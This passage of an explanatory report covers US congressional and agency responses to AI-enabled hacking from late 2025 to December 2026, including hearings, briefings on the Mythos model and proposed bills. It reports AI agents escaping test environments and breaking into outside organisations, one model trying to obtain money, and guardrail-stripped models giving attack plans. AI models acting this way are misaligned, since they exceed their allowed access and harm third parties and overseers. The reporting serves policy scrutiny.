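By February 27, DHS had moved Gottumukkala to its headquarters as director of strategic implementation and made Nick Andersen, CISA's top cybersecurity official, acting director. Axios' *CISA acting director shifted to new role at DHS* (2026) reported that Andersen would serve while Congress reconsidered Sean Plankey, Trump's nominee for the permanent job. Rick Scott, who had reportedly held up Easterly's confirmation in 2021, had blocked Plankey in 2025.

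The move came a month after the ChatGPT story and eight days after Grassley's deadline, but the timing doesn't show that either one caused it. Nextgov/FCW's *CISA acting director moved to new DHS role* (2026) described several leadership shake-ups and incidents as background to the move. Gottumukkala was still facing questions about the polygraph and the staff cuts, and had recently tried to remove CISA's chief information officer, but other political appointees stopped him. A senior DHS official, quoted in MeriTalk's *Gottumukkala Moves to New DHS Role, Andersen Named Acting CISA Director*, said he had "done a remarkable job in a thankless task" and praised him for saving money on contracts. Departments often praise officials they are moving aside, so this isn't good evidence of the reason for the move either.

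Andersen proved more popular. Starks reported in *Could Nick Andersen's leadership outlast the clock on his acting role?* (2026) that lawmakers and officials were pushing in November to keep him even though he was nearing his time limit as acting director. By mid-November, people in the industry were asking whether LoSapio, by then the nominee, would retain him, according to *Some in cyber industry have qualms about Trump’s latest CISA nominee* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

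### Did CISA answer?

Neither Grassley nor CISA appears to have published a reply to the February letter. The agency had an excuse for being late, because DHS funding was due to lapse on February 13, six days before the deadline. But the lapse was long over by June 11, when Grassley (2026) wrote to Andersen about a different leak. He mentioned his February letter and still described its subject as "allegations" that the previous acting director "may have exposed" sensitive information.

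That wording suggests but doesn't prove that Grassley had received nothing that settled the matter. He listed older letters to CISA in the same passage without saying whether the agency had answered them, and agencies sometimes reply to a committee privately.

The June letter concerned a contractor's employee who had reportedly kept passwords and cloud keys for CISA systems in a public folder named "Private-CISA" on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. Some of the keys reportedly kept working for 48 hours after the folder was taken down. On its face, this was the more dangerous leak, because a working key can let a stranger into a system, while a contracting document can at most reveal information about that system. CISA said it had no indication that the incident had compromised any sensitive data.

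Outsiders could also check the GitHub leak. At least two security research companies notified CISA of the exposed folder, and a review of the account linked it to an employee of the contractor Nightwing. By contrast, the evidence about Gottumukkala's uploads is in CISA's logs, the DHS review and whatever OpenAI kept. Grassley again began by asking whether the reporting was accurate, and gave Andersen until June 25 to reply.

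## Congress faces AI models that can hack, late 2025 to December 2026

Between November 2025 and December 2026, members of Congress went from asking what AI could do to a computer network to drafting bills that would let the government block a dangerous model. Politico covered much of this, but Sakellariadis is confirmed as an author of only one of its stories from the period. In late April 2026, he, Aaron Mak and Dana Nickel reported that technology companies were quietly meeting with the White House to discuss cybersecurity and AI, especially Mythos. *Director's note*, Cilluffo's letter to readers of a cybersecurity briefing, names all three reporters.

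Nickel alone wrote the April 22 story about a demonstration of "jailbroken" AI. She and Maggie Miller wrote another on Washington's efforts to set guardrails for AI, according to Cilluffo's later *Director’s note* (2026). Other outlets relayed three more Politico stories without naming the reporters: an April 14 report on government tests of Mythos, an interview with Senator Mark Warner about a Mythos briefing, and a November 18 report, quoted in Political Wire's *Senators Urge ‘Immediate’ Action On AI Cyber Threats* (2026), on a letter from two senators.

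### A Chinese campaign and the first hearing

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers had used its Claude models to automate much of an espionage campaign, and said with high confidence that the Chinese state was behind them. On November 26 three Republican chairmen on the House Homeland Security Committee asked Anthropic, Google and the security company Quantum Xchange to testify. The committee's *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony* (2025) quotes the letters, where the chairmen also warned of "harvest now, decrypt later" spying, in which hackers steal encrypted data today and wait for a computer that can read it.

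Accounts differ on how much of the campaign the AI ran by itself. The committee's press release mentioned "minimal human involvement", the letters said the hackers had automated "substantial portions" of the work, and Nickel called it the first documented case of a fully automated cyberattack in a story the following April. The letters' wording is the safest to rely on, since an attack with even minimal human involvement is not fully automated. The press release also gives the impression that Anthropic was the target, while the letters describe hackers misusing its tools.

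At the hearing on December 17, the companies mostly asked for better ways to share information. Logan Graham, who led the Anthropic team that tests its models for dangerous abilities, wanted fast, confidential channels for warning the government and other companies about new threats. Google's Royal Hansen also wanted more security standards for building and deploying AI. Members of both parties admitted they did not yet know how regulation would work. Josh Brecheen, an Oklahoma Republican who chaired one of the two subcommittees, called the hearing an "exploratory exercise" for members who were not experts. Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity Thought Bubble* (2025) reports that Andy Ogles, who chaired the other subcommittee, suggested a working group with industry. A year later, the existing information-sharing law was about to expire.

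### Mythos and the ban on Anthropic

Anthropic, the company that had warned Congress, had asked the Defense Department to rule out using Claude in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. On February 27, 2026, two months after the hearing, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the Defense Department said it would designate the company a supply-chain risk.

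Anthropic announced Mythos on April 7 and released it to about 50 partners instead of the public. A week later, Politico reported that agencies were quietly sidestepping President Trump's ban on Anthropic. It said the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, was testing how well Mythos could hack, and that staff on at least three congressional committees had held or requested briefings. Rajan (2026) relayed the story for Reuters in *Federal agencies skirt Trump’s Anthropic ban to test its advanced AI model*, but Reuters could not immediately confirm it.

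The ban was weaker by April than the word "sidestepping" suggests. A federal judge in California had temporarily blocked the president's directive on March 26, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026), and the government's central purchasing agency had put Anthropic back on its lists. A Commerce Department official who tested Mythos that month still risked annoying the White House.

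Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* (2026) supported Politico's account of the tests in late April, reporting that both the Commerce Department's testing institute and the National Security Agency (NSA) had Mythos. The NSA's access was more awkward because the agency belongs to the Defense Department, which had also blacklisted Anthropic under a second law that the California ruling did not cover. CISA, which had lost about a third of its staff since early 2025, did not have the model.

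OpenAI and Anthropic each gave House Homeland Security staff a classified briefing in late April, a committee aide told Axios (*OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models*). OpenAI was releasing its own hacking model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, in stages. Mark Warner later told Politico that he and Tom Cotton, the Republican chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, had received a Mythos briefing from General Joshua Rudd, head of the NSA and Cyber Command. Warner gave no details of the briefing.

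### What members saw for themselves

The April 22 demonstration dealt mostly with other dangers, terrorism and mass shootings, according to Nickel's story, which the House Homeland Security Committee reproduced in *ICYMI—Politico* (2026). Researchers from a Department of Homeland Security counterterrorism centre let House members type questions into models that had no safety guardrails. Some were "abliterated", meaning that someone had disabled the mechanism that makes a model refuse harmful requests. The researchers had also asked an ordinary model and an abliterated one to plan an attack on the celebrations of America's 250th anniversary in Washington. The ordinary model refused, but the abliterated one gave step-by-step instructions. Andrew Garbarino, the committee's chairman, asked a model how to kidnap a member of Congress and said it answered in under three seconds.

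August Pfluger, a Texas Republican, said after the session that "guardrails need to be attached", and Ogles said Congress was "light years behind". Their alarm is understandable, but neither Politico nor Axios reported that anyone checked whether the models' instructions would have worked, or how much they added to what a search engine could find. The session also raised a problem for any law aimed at the big AI companies. People can abliterate a model once they have their own copy, so rules on how a company runs its chatbot would not cover the many models that anyone can download.

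On May 13, Anthropic executives showed the House Homeland Security Committee how Mythos finds software vulnerabilities and reasons about them, in one of the first live demonstrations given to Congress. *House Homeland panel gets a rare look at advanced AI tool* (Government Executive, 2026) cites a committee aide as saying the session reinforced the urgency of letting federal agencies, including civilian cyber defenders, use the best American models to find and patch flaws before foreign hackers or criminals could exploit them. A second person familiar with the session said members had asked whether the dispute with the Defense Department was affecting other agencies' access, including CISA's. Members also discussed what such tools would mean for water systems and for state and local governments.

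Both of these sources were anonymous, and the company had run the demonstration of its own product. Members therefore heard about the risks and the remedy from a company that wanted federal agencies as customers. These facts cast little doubt on Mythos's abilities, which the NSA and CAISI had the chance to test.

### How far behind is China?

Ogles's subcommittee held its hearing on June 4, two days after Trump signed an executive order setting up a voluntary framework for the government and companies to evaluate frontier models together. Ogles said a central question for his subcommittee would be how CISA turns early access to these models into practical guidance and repairs for infrastructure operators.

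The witnesses wanted help to reach the weakest defenders first. Sandra Joyce of Google's threat intelligence group said criminals could rent jailbreaking tools for as little as $99 a month, and asked for more cybersecurity grants. Jack Cable, who runs the software security company Corridor, said state and local networks still had many basic vulnerabilities. He put much of the blame on software makers and thought they should use frontier models to find flaws in their own products. Cable also urged Congress to pass the PILLAR Act, which would renew federal cybersecurity grants to states and localities. The House had passed it the previous November.

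Much of the rest of the hearing was about China. Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, said foreign models used to trail American ones by 12 to 18 months but now trailed by only four to six. He thought distillation, training a model on another model's outputs, partly explained the change. Cable said companies choose Chinese models because they are the best available to download and adapt, and argued for competitive American alternatives with safeguards. The House Homeland Security Committee's *AI, Cybersecurity Leaders Stress the Need for US Leadership* (2026) quotes these three witnesses at length but includes nothing from the fourth, Matthew Guariglia of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group.

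In July members of the committee and of the House Select Committee on China simulated what might happen if China had a model as good as Mythos. They played American officials and advisers in the summer of 2027, as China began a huge military exercise around Taiwan and suspected Chinese hackers attacked American ports, railways and airports. Some attacks caused immediate disruption, while others left the hackers with access they could use later. Members had to choose which networks to defend first and how closely to work with the companies that owned them. In the last scenario, attackers used prompt injection, hiding instructions in material that an AI system reads so that it follows them instead of its operator's.

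Michael McCaul, a Texas Republican who led the exercise, concluded that Taiwan was unprepared for a cyberattack and that the United States should consider including cyber weapons in its military sales to allies. The game tested how members would respond to an attack, but it was not evidence that China could carry one out, because the organisers decided what China could do. McCaul was also inconsistent about how far China is behind the United States. *House Homeland, China Select Members Participate in War Game Exercise* (2026), from the House Homeland Security Committee, quotes his prepared statement that China is "no longer months behind us", but he told participants that it was three to five months behind.

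### From letters to bills

Over the summer, concern spread from Chinese hackers to American models. In July an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. On July 30 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into three real organisations. A letter from the Office of Rep. Casar (2026), a Texas Democrat, called for oversight hearings, a full investigation of Anthropic and federal guardrails. After Anthropic replied on August 24, Casar's office sent a follow-up letter asking, among other things, how one model had tried to obtain money, how close it came to succeeding, and when the company's staff were required to report incidents to its leaders and the government.

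Some Republicans were also pressing the administration. In June, a letter from the office of Sen. Budd, a North Carolina Republican, had raised reports that CAISI was under orders to stop publishing its test results (Office of Sen. Budd, 2026). In September, Todd Young of Indiana warned that AI-enabled attacks could hit hospitals and electric grids (Gold, 2026, *Republican presses White House for more AI oversight*).

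The best-known joint effort came from Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican who chairs the Senate Armed Services subcommittee on cybersecurity. In October they wrote to the president's science adviser and to Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who also chairs a White House task force on superintelligence (Senate Commerce Committee, *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach*). They wrote to Clayton again on November 17 to ask for a national defensive effort. *Lawmakers call on White House to develop defensive AI cyber systems* (Greig and Smalley, 2026) quotes the senators' main argument, that AI finds flaws faster than organisations can fix them. Even when a patch exists, testing and installing it across connected systems can take weeks or months.

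Several members have gone further and written bills. The three strongest would each set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, arrange evaluations of frontier models and let the government block dangerous ones, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). They would leave stricter state laws in place. The table compares the three with the senators' letters and a narrower House bill on distillation.

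| Proposal | Sponsors | What it would do | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cantwell–Rounds letters | One Democrat, one Republican | Ask agencies to test models more rigorously, including for escapes from test environments, set safety standards and use AI for defence | Requests to the White House, with no legal force |
| AI Cyber Defense Act | Pat Harrigan (Republican) and George Whitesides (Democrat) | Have the federal standards institute, NIST, write voluntary guidance on distillation and convene an industry roundtable on defensive AI | Announced in October; no committee appears to have voted on it |
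| FRONTIER Act | Lori Trahan (Democrat) | Create the regulator and its blocking power, but no binding federal safety standards | Revised; not law |
| MONITOR Act | Adam Schiff (Democrat) | Require government approval before a company releases an advanced model | Not law |
| SAFE AI Act | Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs (Democrats), Celeste Maloy (Republican) | Put government evaluators inside AI companies, make companies publish and follow safety plans, and hold them liable for harm their models do to outsiders | Discussion draft |

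The SAFE AI Act would intervene the most in companies' daily work, and would let the government limit how fast models' abilities grow. But most of its measures wouldn't take effect for 18 months, a long time given that Meserole puts the American lead at four to six months.

Harrigan's bill is much easier to pass because it requires little of anyone. He fears that China can stay six to 12 months behind at 5 to 10 percent of the cost, then overtake the United States when American investment falters. Johnson (2026) notes in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* that NIST would first have to distinguish distillation attacks from the ordinary sharing that helps open models improve. Voluntary guidance could help a company spot the hundreds of fake accounts that copiers use, but it would do little to the copiers. American companies also already have a strong commercial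 reason to stop them.

Whitesides also helped found a House caucus on AI safety in November. Seven of its 26 founding members are Republicans, according to *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns* (Smalley, 2026).

### Testing by law or by agreement

Supporters of mandatory testing argue that voluntary promises are weak because a company under pressure from competitors can shorten its tests or withhold an embarrassing result. Morgan Plummer of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation told a House hearing on December 2 that Congress should require companies to test their most powerful models for dangerous hacking abilities before release and to report serious incidents to regulators. She also wanted independent evaluators to have enough access to check that safeguards work. Budd's letter strengthens the case for that access, since outsiders can't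 learn much from government tests if the results stay secret.

Testing is also risky, however. The models that broke into outside systems over the summer did so during tests, partly because companies had lowered their guardrails to see what the models could do. A rule that applied only at release would have come too late to prevent those break-ins. Any testing law would also need to set rules for how companies contain a model while they test it.

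Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, who coordinates the government's cybersecurity policy, said on September 10 that the United States and its allies were "buying time for our systems to become more secure", CyberScoop reported. He argued that AI advances exponentially, so a country that falls behind will struggle to catch up, and that the government must balance rapid innovation against keeping the technology from adversaries. Later that month he described plans to build AI into the defences of critical infrastructure and urged chief executives to monitor their AI agents (Starks, 2026, *US is looking to weave AI into critical infrastructure for cybersecurity*).

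This is a reasonable argument against rules that slow American companies without making anyone safer, but a weaker one against testing before release. If Chinese developers keep up partly by distilling American models, they need access to those models, so a month's delay for tests would slow them too. Extra time also helps only if there are enough people to repair systems. Former officials and industry sources told Axios that the cuts had left CISA poorly placed to deal with AI-driven hacking.

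Politico reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent pushed for executive action on AI because he worried that Cairncross was moving too slowly to protect infrastructure and the financial system. Lawfare, which relayed the story, found Cairncross's reported opposition to a more aggressive response hard to reconcile with his earlier policy positions.

### The December hearing

Plummer was speaking to two subcommittees of the House Oversight Committee at a hearing titled *Defend, Detect, Disclose*. Democrats, who had won both chambers of Congress a month earlier, promised at the hearing to investigate AI companies and introduce new rules from January. Maxwell Frost, a Florida Democrat, said companies whose models could carry out such breaches had to secure their own systems and could not use the excuse that the models were too strong to control. *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone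 on AI, regulation* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Republicans complained instead that the government was not enforcing existing laws.

Before Congress wrote new laws, Eric Burlison, a Missouri Republican, wanted to know where existing laws against fraud, theft and unauthorised access fell short. He also doubted the value of a regulation that took two or three years to develop, because the technology would have changed by then. That is a good objection to detailed technical rules, but a duty to report break-ins would stay relevant for longer because it would also apply to future models.

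One answer to Burlison's first question is in the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. To convict someone under it, prosecutors must show that the person meant to get into a computer without permission. In many of the summer's incidents, nobody had asked the AI agent to break in. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Burlison's state, had already suggested amending the act to make developers criminally liable for their agents' hacks.

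Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, which favours using existing law, preferred to hold companies responsible for carelessness. He argued that the Federal Trade Commission could investigate whether they took reasonable care, because people had designed the test environments, issued the passwords and supervised the runs. White reports in *US House subcommittee weighs AI policy options amid growing cyber incidents* that Chilson was nonetheless open to a clearly defined duty to reduce grave risks from frontier AI if current law gave developers too little reason to avoid catastrophe. His position is closer to Plummer's than the party lines suggest, though she wants the obligations in place before an accident.

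Nick Leiserson of the Institute for Security and Technology, a research group, brought the hearing back to CISA, which still had not put the 2022 incident-reporting law into effect. Without it, he said, the government would have only a very narrow view of break-ins at private companies. He also said the government had to help the many organisations that could not afford to defend themselves. Nancy Mace, the South Carolina Republican who chairs the cybersecurity subcommittee, suggested that private organisations might have to lead.

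The hearing took place amid news that AI could break some encryption. The House Homeland Security Committee has scheduled a hearing on frontier AI and encryption for December 10. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not become law when this Congress ends in early January. Democrats will then control the committees and their subpoena power, but they will still need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to enact a proposal like the MONITOR Act.
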